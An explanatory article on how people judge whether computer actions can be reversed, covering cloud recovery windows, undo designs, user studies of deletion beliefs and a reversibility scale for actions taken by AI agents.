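# How Users Perceive the Reversibility of Computer Actions

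## What makes a computer action reversible?

A computer action is reversible for a given person if they can undo its effects within a given time, using the means available to them. Typing a word, deleting a photograph, paying an invoice and sending a message differ greatly in how reversible they are. People use a mental model, their working idea of how the system behaves, to predict which actions they could undo, and they act on that prediction.

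People now use the same predictions to decide what to let software do for them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions with software tools on a user's behalf. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) limits the term to systems that take several steps and leave observable effects, such as written files and sent messages. Some agents pause before a step and show an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny the action. The person answering has to judge, among other things, whether anyone could correct the action's effects later.

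### One folder, several answers

Suppose an agent tidying an office worker's cloud storage asks to delete a folder that several colleagues use. Whether the worker could reverse the deletion depends first on who owns the folder. On OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, people cannot restore a folder that someone else shared with them, according to Microsoft's *Restore deleted files or folders in OneDrive*. If the worker owns the folder and a colleague deletes its contents, they go to the worker's recycle bin. On SharePoint, Microsoft's shared workspace for teams, any member of a site can restore files that another member deleted, except those in folders hidden from them, according to UConn's *Recover Deleted Folders/Files from SharePoint*.

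Whether a deletion can be reversed also depends on when it happened. OneDrive and Google Drive both use soft deletion, which hides an item or moves it to a trash folder instead of destroying it. The time during which someone can still restore the item is called the recovery window. On OneDrive, it is 30 days for a personal account and 93 days for a work or school account, unless an administrator has changed the setting. Google Drive also keeps items in the trash for 30 days. After a user empties the trash, an administrator has another 25 days to restore the items, according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*. The administrator cannot restore a single file and has to restore everything the user removed within a range of dates. The data may take several days to reappear, and the user must then share it with colleagues again.

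Whether an action can be reversed also depends on what other people have done since. According to Google, when the owner of a Google Drive file moves it to the trash, others can still open it until it is permanently deleted. Colleagues may therefore first notice the loss on the day the owner can no longer restore the file. They may also have kept working in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that restoring a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later changes, even if the restoration works perfectly for the person who wanted it.

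### Three conditions for exact restoration

Restoration, in the strict sense, returns the affected data or system to its exact earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi, who work at the Singapore company Two Much Labs, set three conditions for it:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history the person can reach or in a copy made before the action.
2. The same person already has the power to write that state back, without anyone else stepping in.
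3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

They note that an audit log may meet the first condition but neither of the others. The shared OneDrive folder fails the second condition for a worker who received it from a colleague, even while its contents remain intact in the colleague's recycle bin. Google's 25-day route also fails this condition for ordinary users, because only an administrator can use it. That route doesn't restore the files exactly either, since they return without their sharing settings, so a menu command called "Restore" may not fully restore what was deleted.

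Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, has an older and simpler definition. According to *POLAR* (2026), a method for screening agents' tool calls, this definition counts an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the initial state. It covers whether a way back exists, but not whether the person asking has permission to take it or whether a customer has read the page in the meantime. *POLAR* also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which fits the folder example better than a yes-or-no answer.

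The three conditions alone do not protect work done after the action. Waghmare and Sufi treat protecting that work as a separate requirement. In their recovery tests, they found that a file or database could match its starting state exactly even though a later contribution was lost.

### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi propose a scale of five classes for actions that don't meet all of the conditions. Two of the examples below involve Git, which programmers use to record versions of a project. Each recorded version is called a commit.

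| Class | What it takes to recover | Example | Suggested rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Viewing the changes that will go into the next Git commit | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the person can write it back, and nobody outside their control has seen the change | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget the person has approved |
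| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also takes in changes to access, passwords, availability and physical things | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices: the action discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or offset | Delivering content to outsiders | Never act alone |

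An action's worst effect determines its class, and a tool that the scheme does not cover counts as R4 until someone describes it. An R4 action can still go ahead if a person explicitly authorises it. By default, the scheme's accompanying software asks for approval at R2, R3 and R4, and applies the user's existing permissions to R0 and R1.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 31 as R1 and 115 as R4. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and a reviewer often disagreed with them, so they cannot be used to estimate how often real actions are irreversible. But they do suggest that the three conditions are demanding when applied to individual tools.

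Reversibility also differs from severity. A compensable action may hurt people badly before anyone compensates for it, and an irreversible one may be trivial, such as sending a cheerful message to the wrong colleague.

### Restoration and compensation

The line between R1 and R2 separates restoration from compensation, which is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. Refunds and correction messages are compensation. The difference can be tiny. For example, deleting a newly created table in SQLite, a common database program, sometimes leaves an empty internal table behind. Waghmare and Sufi count that as compensation because the database is not exactly as it was before.

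Zhai and colleagues put the distinction in symbols. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

which means that carrying out *a* and then its inverse amounts to having done nothing ("id" is the identity, the operation that leaves everything unchanged). Creating a file and deleting it is their example. A compensable action has no exact inverse, only a follow-up that leaves the world in a state acceptable under the user's revised wishes. They give the case of a booked ticket that the traveller can cancel for a fee.

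The idea of compensating for an action comes from database engineering. In what engineers call a saga, a long job is split into steps, each paired with a compensating step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), which applies the method to cloud services, identifies a weakness in it, which is that the original effect stays visible until the compensation runs. The same problem occurs in everyday life. If someone books a seat by mistake and cancels an hour later, nobody else can buy that seat during the hour.

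Specialists disagree about which actions can be compensated. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because a correction can follow it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats a mistaken notification the same way. *AtomicFaaS* lists a sent email among effects that nothing can compensate, and Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even where the sender can delete the stored message. They seem to disagree about what the effect of an email is. If an email gives the wrong time for a meeting, a second message can correct the recipient's false belief, but it cannot make the recipient forget a list of salaries. A single label for "send email" will therefore be wrong for one of these emails. The stricter label seems the safer default for an agent that cannot tell them apart, though it means more prompts.

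Many AI agents save checkpoints to which a user can roll back their work, but doing so may not undo everything the agent did. Zhai and colleagues separate the agent's own context, which the system can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the world, which it can only partly reverse. Better planning cannot make those changes reversible, just as it cannot unsend a delivered email. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Removing a draft can restore the local state, but deleting the record of a message does not retract one already delivered. Research on long-running agents has given little attention to rollback of any sort, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

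### Windows, stages and residue

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2025) sorts phone actions into five categories of reversibility. The initial version had three: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. In four workshops, 12 specialists in language models, AI safety and user interfaces concluded that three categories were too few. In the final version, the first category is still instantly reversible actions, such as switching to dark mode. The second covers actions that take several steps to reverse, such as deleting an account that the user can restore after proving ownership. In the third, the user must take the steps within a time limit, as in messaging apps that let a sender retract a message for two minutes. In the fourth, reversibility depends on the stage of the process. For example, a customer can simply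 cancel an order before it ships, but afterwards has to send the goods back. The fifth covers actions that the user cannot reverse without outside help, such as deleting an account that only customer service can restore.

Deleted accounts appear under two categories in that list because providers' policies differ, and a user looking at the delete button may not be able to tell which policy applies. The categories show how specialists sort actions, so they aren't evidence of how ordinary users do. Even trained annotators often disagreed about which category an action belonged in.

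Deleted data can often be recovered in several stages, each controlled by different people. Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin* describes how this works in SharePoint. A deleted file goes to the site's recycle bin, where members can retrieve it. If someone empties that bin, the file moves to a second one, open only to administrators and owners, for the rest of the 93-day retention period. After the final deletion, Microsoft keeps backups for 14 more days, but an administrator has to ask its support staff for them, and they can restore only an entire site collection, not a single file. At each stage, the decision to restore moves further from the person who made the mistake, and the repair becomes less precise. Files may also be lost before the 93 days are up, because the second bin starts purging its oldest items when it exceeds its quota.

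Zhang and colleagues have a separate category for what a reversal leaves behind. Undoing a formatting change in a document returns it to its initial state. Reverting an edit in a shared document leaves the edit in the history, where others can read it. Cancelling an order has new effects, such as confirmation emails. These effects make actions harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notifications when assigning a class, but acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification might assign a higher one. Under their convention, deleting a folder would not become irreversible because it triggered automatic emails to the office, even if colleagues had already read them.

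### When someone can recover the data and its owner cannot

The common claim that deleted files are never really gone is partly true, but it concerns whether anyone could recover a file, while a worried owner wants to know whether they can get it back themselves. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warns in *Protecting Data on Old Devices You Don’t Use Anymore* that deletion merely allows the operating system to write over the data eventually. Until then, an attacker with the right skills may recover part of a file, or sometimes all of it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Sanitization and disposal of electronic devices* likewise treats deleted data as recoverable and overwritten data as lost. NIST, the US standards institute, defines securely wiping a device in its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so recoverability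 in this sense depends on who is trying and how hard.

A deleted file can be lost to its owner almost at once, even while fragments remain for a forensic examiner to find. *SSD Forensic* (2023) reports a test in which the experimenter saved 70 files of various types on a solid-state drive, deleted them all, and took forensic images of the drive after one minute, one hour and 12 hours. The operating system's TRIM feature, which tells the drive which data it may clear, was on. No file was recovered with its original hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the contents change. The recovered files were corrupt, and two database files disappeared within a couple of hours. The test used only one 64-gigabyte drive, and other hardware may behave differently.

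The same gap exists in offices, even when recovering the data doesn't require forensics. Some organisations use Google Vault to archive records they must retain, and a Vault user may be able to find and export a file long after the 25-day limit has passed. But Google offers no way to restore the file directly to the employee's Drive. It is still missing from the employee's folder, and the employee may not know that Vault exists.

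### Two ways of being wrong

People can misjudge reversibility in either direction. They overestimate it when they believe they can undo an action that is in fact permanent. They may then skip a backup or approve an agent's request without reading it, and discover too late that they can't undo the result. *Task-State Governance* calls this the "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility" and proposes a rollback screen that marks the effects rollback cannot compensate for. The paper anticipates this danger but does not measure how many people hold the illusion.

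People underestimate reversibility when they believe they cannot undo an action that is in fact reversible. The harm is easier to miss than the harm of overestimating it. Someone who thinks a deleted folder is gone may spend a weekend rebuilding it, or may not open the recycle bin before the recovery period ends and the folder is permanently deleted. Someone answering approval prompts may refuse useful work, or deliberate at length over deletions that could be undone from a recycle bin for three months.

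Underestimating how reversible a deletion is does a different kind of harm when a stranger can recover the files. Someone who empties the trash and sells the laptop, believing the files are gone, may be giving them to the buyer. This is why CISA advises against relying on deletion to protect sensitive data. The owner can also overestimate and underestimate reversibility for the same file, expecting to be able to recover it if necessary but expecting that nobody else could.

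## What do people expect the undo command to do?

Undo is the most familiar way to reverse an action on a computer. A person presses Ctrl+Z and their last change disappears. But programs differ in what they treat as the last change, especially when several people edit the same document, and undo works for only a small part of what people do with computers.

### A stack of edits

Most programs record edits in a stack, a list in which the newest item goes on top and comes off first. When someone presses undo, the program takes the top edit off the stack and reverses it. Sometimes it can work out the inverse from the edit itself. If someone moved a shape two centimetres to the right, the program moves it two centimetres to the left. But to restore a deleted paragraph, it needs a stored copy of the text.

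After an undo, the program puts the reversal on a second stack, ready for redo. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (Stewen and Kleppmann, 2024) describes redo as an "undo of an undo". In most programs, making a new edit empties the redo stack. Otherwise the history would branch, and redo would have to offer a choice of branches. The text editor Vim keeps the branches, which Stewen and Kleppmann call unusual.

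Emptying the redo stack can destroy work. People often press undo many times to look at an older version, intending to come straight back. If they accidentally type a letter before returning, they can no longer redo the edits they undid, and undoing the letter doesn't help. In *Reflections on Undo*, Mancini, Dix and Levialdi call such a moment a commitment point, because an earlier decision becomes irrevocable. They see it as a source of new risk, since people rely on undo to avoid committing themselves too early.

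### Taking back one edit out of five

Suppose someone makes five edits to a diagram:

1. Draw a circle.
2. Draw a box.
3. Type "Sales" in the box.
4. Colour the circle red.
5. Move the circle to the left.

The user now wants to undo only the box. *Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo*, by Cass and Fernandes, defines three kinds of undo, and the result depends on which one the program has.

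| Kind of undo | How it removes the box | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Reverses the latest edit each time, so the person presses undo four times | The circle, uncoloured and back where it started |
| Script selective | Gives the result of making the other four edits without the box | The red circle on the left, and a typing command with no box to act on |
| Cascading selective | Removes the box and the edits that depend on it | The red circle on the left |

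Most applications use linear undo, which reverses actions one at a time, starting with the most recent. If a person draws a box, then colours and moves a circle, they can't undo the box without first undoing both changes to the circle. Redo would bring back the box before it restored those changes, so the person has to colour and move the circle again.

Script selective undo treats the session as a script from which the person deletes one line. The script model goes back to Archer, Conway and Schneider (1984), who distinguished the full record of what a user did from the commands still in effect and those waiting for redo. If the person removed the box from the diagram this way, the program would have to drop the word "Sales" or move it elsewhere. An earlier design by Thomas Berlage refused any undo that would make a later edit meaningless, so the person could not remove the box while the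 label was in it.

Cass and Fernandes proposed cascading undo to get out of such dead ends. Because it also undoes actions the person didn't select, they wanted the program to show those actions beforehand and let the person overrule it.

Selective undo can be ambiguous even when every edit still makes sense. In an example from Cass and Fernandes, a writer types "hello", puts it in italics, copies it and pastes it elsewhere. If the writer undoes the italics, script undo removes them from both copies, while Berlage's version removes them only from the original. Either could be what the writer wanted. The software may also be unable to detect some dependencies. A programmer might rename part of a program and then choose names for two new parts to match. If the programmer undoes the renaming, the other two names should arguably change as well, but perhaps only the programmer knows they are connected.

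### How undo became a standard command

The first system with an undo feature was reportedly FRESS, a text editor that Brown University began developing in 1968. Warren Teitelman had built the command into a programming tool by 1971, and Xerox's Bravo editor had it in 1974. In 1976, IBM researchers Lance Miller and John Thomas recommended letting people undo at least their latest command. Apple later required standard Macintosh applications to put Undo first in the Edit menu. Many early versions could undo only one step, but undoing many steps became common on personal computers during the 1980s and 1990s.

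Mancini and colleagues trace the design principle of easy reversal to Ben Shneiderman's 1982 paper on direct manipulation, the style of interface in which people act on visible objects instead of typing commands. They describe easy undo, by whatever means, as a key feature of direct manipulation. The usual argument for the principle is that people learn a program by trying things out. UC Irvine's *UNDO*, a set of guidelines for interface designers, makes this argument and recommends making everything undoable if possible. In *Alas I am Undone*, Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) warned that encouraging people to explore is fine only as long as undo always works.

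### What should a second undo do?

Agreeing that programs should have undo did not settle how it should behave. The obvious rule is that any command followed by undo amounts to having done nothing. If undo is a command like any other, the rule should also hold when someone undoes an undo:

*c*, then undo ≡ nothing

undo, then undo ≡ nothing

Mancini and colleagues explain why no realistic program can satisfy both lines. Suppose a document starts in state *s*₀. Someone gives command *a*, which produces state *s*ₐ, and then presses undo, which restores *s*₀. By the second line, pressing undo again must produce *s*ₐ. If they had given command *b* instead, the second undo would have to produce *s*_b. But the program is in *s*₀ before the second undo in both cases, so it must do the same thing in both, and *s*ₐ and *s*_b must be the same state. Since *a* and *b* could be any commands, every command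 would have the same effect, and the system could have at most two states.

Programs store a history of edits separately from the document. This history determines what the next undo does, so undo can behave differently even when the text looks the same. Designers still have to choose what a second undo does. In Microsoft Word 5, it reversed the first, so repeated undos switched between two versions of the text. In Word 6, it went back one more edit. Emacs, a text editor popular with programmers, also records the undos themselves, so someone who keeps undoing can see their earlier undos and redos replayed. A person who learned undo in one of these programs could easily mispredict what it does in another.

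### What people predict and what they want

There is some evidence that experienced users mispredict what undo will do. Mancini and colleagues cite a 1992 University of York study by Wright, Monk and Harrison, in which experienced Word users had great difficulty working out what undo would do in some contexts. They regarded Word's undo as relatively simple, so they asked whether the difficulty lay in undo itself. They give no error rate, and the command has changed since. The result shows that regular use did not guarantee an accurate understanding of undo, but it doesn't show how often people mispredict it today.

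Cass, Fernandes and Polidore (2006) noted in *An empirical evaluation of undo mechanisms* that researchers had proposed many models of undo without testing which came closest to users' expectations. They asked people to perform an undo without guidance, and compared the results with linear, script selective and cascading selective undo. People tended to favour an undo that took account of dependencies between their actions, and preferred this aspect of cascading undo to the other two models. In the diagram, that would mean removing the box together with its label and leaving the red circle alone.

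The finding comes from a single application, and it concerns what people want undo to do, which may differ from what they expect Ctrl+Z to do in the program they are using. Someone may want cascading undo while knowing that their word processor offers only linear undo. The finding is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge what they can undo. It does suggest that linear undo, which most applications have, poorly matches what people want when they take back an older edit.

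### "My last edit" and "the last edit"

In a shared document, the most recent edit may belong to someone else. Global undo reverses the latest edit by anyone, while local undo reverses the latest edit by the person who presses the key. Suppose Ana colours one rectangle red and then Ben colours another green. If Ana presses undo, global undo removes Ben's green and local undo removes her own red.

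Stewen and Kleppmann tested Google Sheets, Google Slides, the online versions of Excel and PowerPoint, the design tool Figma and the whiteboard Miro. All except Miro used local undo. Stewen and Kleppmann think most designers chose local undo because global undo relies on people watching each other's changes. With global undo, if the two rectangles are on different pages, Ana sees nothing happen when she presses undo, and Ben loses his work for no apparent reason.

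Local undo can also remove a colleague's work. Suppose a rectangle starts out black, Ana colours it red, and Ben then colours it green. When Ana presses undo, the five programs restore the black from before her edit, which also removes Ben's green. Miro avoids this by disabling Ana's undo once Ben has changed the object. If Ana and Ben had coloured different rectangles, a program could remove her edit and leave his alone, because the order of the edits wouldn't affect the result. The order does matter when they edit the same rectangle, and there may be no result that both of them would expect.

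Product instructions may not prepare people to use undo on something that someone else has also edited. Atlassian's *Undo, redo, and version history in whiteboards* says that undo "only reverts your own changes". That is clear enough when two people are working on different notes, but it doesn't explain what happens after both have edited the same one.

Stewen and Kleppmann believe that users expect local undo, though they tested software and did not ask users. *Regional undo/redo techniques for large interactive surfaces* (Seifried and colleagues, 2012) reports a preliminary study of people sharing a large interactive whiteboard. These users expected undo to apply to a region of the board, rather than global or personal undo. The researchers then built three versions that chose the region automatically. People most preferred the one based on their field of view, while the one that grouped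 items by content produced the most errors. Both views of what users expect could be right, because people standing at the same board may think in terms of areas more than people working on separate screens do.

*Just Undo It* (Rasch, Perzl and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of undo in virtual reality. Sixteen pairs of people stacked blocks into the tallest tower they could in four minutes, working either on a joint tower or on separate towers with a transparent wall between them. "World undo" reversed the latest change by either person, even on the far side of the wall. When building separate towers, participants rated world undo as more disturbing and less enjoyable than individual undo. One complained that the other player was "constantly undermining my efforts". On a joint tower, the ratings for the two kinds did not differ significantly. People's preference thus seems to depend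 on whether they are sharing the work.

A third version let participants choose a block and undo only its movements. They rated its workload at 42.0 on a 100-point scale, about as high as with no undo at all (40.1) and higher than with individual undo (34.4). Some disliked having to remember the order in which to undo the blocks. This may be the same problem as with the box and its label, since each block in a tower depends on those beneath it. Rasch and colleagues did not test a cascading version. They also let participants practise each kind of undo for a minute first, so the ratings don't measure what people would have predicted beforehand.

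Sometimes the software, rather than the user, makes the latest change. If a program automatically corrects a word that someone has just typed, undo might reverse only the correction or remove the whole word. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, which gives advice on designing AI systems, recommends telling users about an automatic change and giving them a way to reverse it. One common pitfall it lists is that users may not know which of the system's outputs their correction applies to.

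### Where undo stops

Undo generally works within one program. If someone copies a chart from a spreadsheet into a report and presses undo in the report, the chart disappears from the report and the spreadsheet stays as it was. Many programs discard the undo history when the person closes the document, and some limit its length. Microsoft Paint allowed only three steps before Windows 7 raised the limit to 50. Some actions, such as saving a file, are never recorded in a form that undo can reverse.

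Atlassian lists the whiteboard actions that undo covers, including moving elements, editing text and changing text alignment. To go further back, a user has to open the version history, which holds everyone's changes from the last 30 days and restores the entire board.

Undo is even more limited once an action affects a server or another person. Cass and Fernandes give the example of buying an airline ticket online, where the date and the type of ticket may determine whether the buyer can undo the purchase. The undo stack on the buyer's computer can't determine whether the purchase is reversible.

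In *Giving undo attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) argued that designers should treat undo as a user's intention to be supported rather than as a system command. Someone who wants yesterday's document back may use version history, the trash or retyping, all of which serve the same intention. This helps explain why people might overestimate what the undo command can do. They know what they want back but may not know which of their actions the program has recorded.

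None of the experiments described here measured whether people know which actions undo can reverse. In its guidelines for designers, UC Irvine predicts, without supporting data, that people will easily understand that they cannot undo actions with external effects, but will find this hard to understand about actions with purely local effects, such as saving or overwriting a document. If that is right, people overestimate undo mostly on their own computers, where an action looks like just another edit. Researchers could test this, if they haven't already, by asking people which actions on a list Ctrl+Z would reverse and then having them try each one.

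## Do people know when deleted files can be recovered?

Undo rarely brings back a file that someone deleted last week. To get it back, they need to find it in the trash, restore it from a backup or ask a colleague who kept a copy. They also need to know that the file still exists, who can restore it and how long they have to recover it.

Most researchers who study beliefs about deletion are interested in privacy, so they ask whether people realise that deleted data persists. Someone who wrongly thinks an embarrassing photo is gone may be exposed later. Researchers seldom ask whether people could get back a file they need. Someone could correctly believe that a provider still holds a deleted file but wrongly expect to get it back.

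### What happens to a deleted file

On an ordinary computer, a deleted file usually goes through three stages:

1. The computer moves the file to the trash and records where it came from. The contents don't change, and the user can put the file back with a click or two.
2. When the user empties the trash, the computer removes the file's entry from the index that shows where each file sits on the disk. The contents may still be there, but no ordinary command leads to them.
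3. The computer eventually writes new data over the space.

Recovery software can sometimes find a file in the second stage, but in the solid-state drive test described earlier, no file came back intact.

A backup made the night before a deletion is unaffected by all three stages and lasts until the backup software discards it. The owner can restore the file from it without forensic skill, but loses any changes made after the backup.

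Cloud services add their own recovery windows. Google Drive, for example, keeps deleted files in the trash for 30 days. Whether a "permanently deleted" file can still be recovered depends on the service. Users of the file-sharing service SugarSync can never recover one, according to Redgate's *Deleting Files in the Cloud*. In an organisation that uses Google Drive, an administrator may be able to recover the file.

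Some deletions skip the trash. On Windows, this happens when someone presses Shift+Delete, and usually when they delete a file from a network drive or USB stick. Macs keep a trash folder on USB sticks, so whether a deletion from a stick is reversible can depend on the computer used. On Macs and Linux machines, the typed command `rm` removes a file without moving it to the trash. Many AI agents work by running typed commands, so a person who approves a deletion may wrongly expect the file to go to the trash.

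None of the studies described below tested whether people know about these exceptions. Someone who has deleted files only by dragging them to the trash has had little chance to learn about the exceptions.

### What the wastebasket suggests

Apple put a wastebasket on the screen of its Lisa computer in 1983 and a trash can on the Macintosh a year later. Microsoft followed with the Recycle Bin in Windows 95. The picture helps people guess correctly that they can take a deleted file out again until somebody empties the basket.

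The wastebasket metaphor is a poor guide to whom a deletion affects and which files can be recovered. Deleting a file from a shared folder may remove it for everyone, while throwing away a printed memo leaves a colleague's copy intact. The Windows Recycle Bin also usually does not keep files deleted from a USB stick, although a real wastebasket holds whatever people drop into it.

In *What Users Want From Cloud Deletion and the Information They Need*, Ramokapane, Such and Rashid (2022) asked 20 people how they would like cloud services to delete their files. They first had the participants sort household waste among a fireplace, a shredder and three kinds of bin, to stop them from bringing in metaphors of their own. The exercise also drew attention to whether disposal can be undone, which a single trash icon doesn't show. Someone can retrieve an old bank statement from a recycling bin but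 not from a fireplace.

### Drawing what happens after "Delete"

Murillo, Kramm and colleagues at Google interviewed 22 people in Germany for *If I press delete, it's gone* (2018), the best-known study of beliefs about deletion. They asked each person to draw what happens after pressing Delete, first in general and then for an email and a social media post. They also ran two focus groups with seven experts who worked on deleting and retaining data at a large technology company.

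Four of the 22 had what the researchers call a UI-Based view and described only what they could see in the user interface. They would tick an email, press the button and watch it go to the trash. They thought the process was over within seconds. The other 18 had a Backend-Aware view and described something happening out of sight, on a server or in "the cloud". One of them imagined that the provider moved deleted data to a second, "trash" server, but did not know what happened to it there.

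The experts agreed on six things that would help ordinary users to know. Murillo and colleagues counted how many participants mentioned each of them at least once:

| What the experts thought users should know | Participants who mentioned it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Something happens beyond the interface | 18 |
| Deletion takes time | 16 |
| Identical data may exist in backups and other services | 7 |
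| Other people may hold copies | 7 |
| The service may keep conclusions it drew from the data | 1 |
| The service may first cut the link between the data and the user | 1 |

The count includes brief and inaccurate remarks. The researchers also warn that their two categories reflect how complex a person's view was, not whether it was correct. Someone with a UI-Based view may know exactly where to find a deleted email, because the trash folder is part of the interface, while someone who draws three servers may not know how to get anything back from them. The study therefore doesn't show that 18 of 22 people understood what they could recover.

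For each scenario, the interviewers asked participants whether they could still recover the item after the last step in their drawing, and whether the provider could. The paper doesn't tally the answers, but some of its other results are relevant. Seven participants said that an email is permanently deleted only once it has also been deleted from the trash. Six said that providers keep deleted emails for a limited period, but could not specify how long.

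Eleven participants thought social media companies keep backups for their own purposes, and three thought the same of email providers. Only two people in the email scenario and one in the social media scenario thought backups were there to help users recover something they had deleted by accident. Those who thought backups served the companies may well have been right, since ordinary users usually can't access them. This suggests that people can know copies survive without counting on them for their own use.

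These results don't show how many people would fail to recover an email. A participant who never mentioned the trash may have known about it and thought it too obvious to bring up. The sample was also small, and everyone in it regularly deleted things online.

### Gone, or just out of reach?

Ramokapane, Rashid and Such addressed file recovery more directly. In late 2016 they interviewed 26 people recruited in and around Lancaster, England, who used services such as Dropbox, Google Drive and Box. Ramokapane's thesis, *Usable Assured Deletion in the Cloud* (2019), describes the results in detail. It reports 26 interviews but gives counts out of 27, so the counts are best read as approximate.

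Five participants believed that deletion in the cloud was instant and permanent, and that nobody could recover a file once it disappeared from view. If their service had a folder for deleted items, as Box did, they underestimated how reversible deletion was and had no reason to look there.

Others believed that providers never really delete anything, and that companies keep deleted files for advertising or research in a secondary store that users can't access. Ramokapane reports that some of those who thought deletion was permanent also believed that online services do not delete data, and treats this as a conflict in their thinking. But the two beliefs are compatible if "permanent" means that the user can't get the file back. One participant said of a deleted file that it was "probably still stored somewhere, but I don't have immediate access to it". That is a fair description of a file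 in a provider's backup, but it would be a serious mistake about a file in the trash, which the user can still restore.

Some participants did not understand what a deleted-items folder was, or that a service might keep files in it for a set period. Seven said they had no trouble deleting files but had too little information to tell whether the deletion was permanent.

People in some other interviews understood deletion better. According to Ramokapane and colleagues, Ion and colleagues studied 36 cloud users and found that most did not regard deletion as instant and permanent. They thought they could recover files for some time afterwards, but did not know how long services kept the data. In a separate study comparing generations, however, younger participants believed that deletion was instant and permanent.

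These studies suggest that many people know deleted files can be recovered for a limited time, but few know how long. People who don't know the limit can miss their chance to recover a file. For example, a Google Drive user who believes that deleted files stay in the trash "for a while" may put off looking until day 31, after the 30-day limit has passed.

Larger surveys don't settle the question because they are about whether deleted data persists. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Misconceptions*, Wermke, Huaman and colleagues (2020) surveyed 200 users of online office software, about half in the United States and the rest in German-speaking countries. They asked participants who would still have copies of a document after they had deleted their own version. A participant could answer correctly without knowing whether they could access any of those copies themselves. Participants seemed aware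 of the basics of online storage but were somewhat unsure who had access to their documents.

### One deletion, many copies

Synchronisation software keeps the contents of a folder the same on several devices. If someone adds a photo to the folder on their laptop, a copy appears on their desktop computer. If they delete the photo from the laptop, the software deletes it from the desktop as well. People who think the copies are separate may delete one and lose the other, which they meant to keep.

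Marshall and Tang (2012), in *That syncing feeling*, surveyed 106 people about file-sharing services and interviewed 19 of them. In perhaps the most common misconception they found about shared folders, people deleted files from their own computers to save space without realizing that the files would also disappear from everyone else's. One manager deleted a colleague's huge folder when she thought she was tidying up. Another user made the same mistake with their own computers. They removed large files from Dropbox on one and later found them missing from another.

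A third interviewee dragged a student's finished dissertation out of a Dropbox folder he shared with the rest of the examining committee, expecting to make a copy. The file vanished from the folder, so he quickly dragged it back. He could easily reverse the deletion because he noticed it at once and still had the file. The manager, by contrast, had no reason to suspect a problem. The paper doesn't say whether her colleague got the folder back.

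These stories show how people accidentally delete files, but not how often. Marshall and Tang recruited early users through social media and email groups, and at least one of the services they discuss, Microsoft's LiveMesh, no longer exists.

The Lancaster interviews included a more systematic test. Participants imagined that Alice had shared a folder with Jane and Johnny. They had to say what would happen if Johnny deleted one file from it, and what would happen if he deleted the folder itself. The correct answers depended on the service. This is how Ramokapane describes them at the time of the interviews, and providers may have changed them since:

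| Service in late 2016 | Johnny deletes one file | Johnny deletes the whole folder |
|---|---|---|
| Dropbox | Everyone loses it | Johnny leaves the folder, and the others keep it |
| Google Drive | Everyone loses it, if Alice has let Johnny delete files | Johnny can't delete it and can only ask to be removed |
| Box | Everyone loses it, and the others get a notification | Johnny can't delete it |
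| OneDrive | Everyone loses it, if Johnny has permission to edit, and it goes to Alice | Only Johnny loses it |

Fifteen participants knew that deleting something from a shared folder could remove it for everyone. Three thought that only their own copy would go. One of them compared it to deleting a WhatsApp message, which the other person would still have. Oddly, the thesis lists the belief held by three people as "popular" and the one held by 15 as "uncommon". By these counts, most people were right about a single file. But they would have been wrong to apply the same rule to the whole folder, because Johnny's colleagues would have kept it on all four services.

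Participants who correctly expected a deletion to affect everyone often left files they no longer needed in the folder, to be on the safe side. This caution makes more sense if nobody can restore the file than if Alice can retrieve it from her trash. In the scenarios, participants had to say who would still have access to the file, not who could restore it, so their answers don't show which possibility they had in mind.

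Even for someone who knows that deleting a shared file removes it for everyone, it can be hard to guess where the file goes. *Managing Deleted Files*, the manual for ownCloud, a file-sharing system that organisations can run themselves, describes a folder that one user shares with two others. When the second user deletes a file from the folder, it goes to that user's trash and the owner's trash, but not the third user's. The third user would be wrong to conclude that the file is gone for good, because either of the others could restore it.

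People also make the opposite mistake and expect a deletion to remove other copies when it doesn't. Four of the Lancaster participants thought that if an app automatically saved their photos to the cloud, deleting a photo in the app would delete the cloud copy too, which isn't always true. Someone with this belief may leave a private photo online, or think they have lost a photo that is still in their account. Three others deleted files from a synchronised folder while their computer was offline, and expected the files to disappear from the cloud immediately. Until the computer reconnected, they could still have downloaded the files from the service's website.

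### Old phones and laptops

When people get rid of a device, they want its files to be unrecoverable. *Concerned but Ineffective* (Ceci, Khan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 131 people about their old devices and interviewed 35 of them. Only 11 said they had not tried to remove personal data before disposing of a device, according to the trade publication Resource Recycling. But a quarter reported using insecure methods to erase it. In the interviews, Ceci and colleagues traced poor practice to misleading deletion screens, a lack of knowledge, and slow, complicated wiping procedures.

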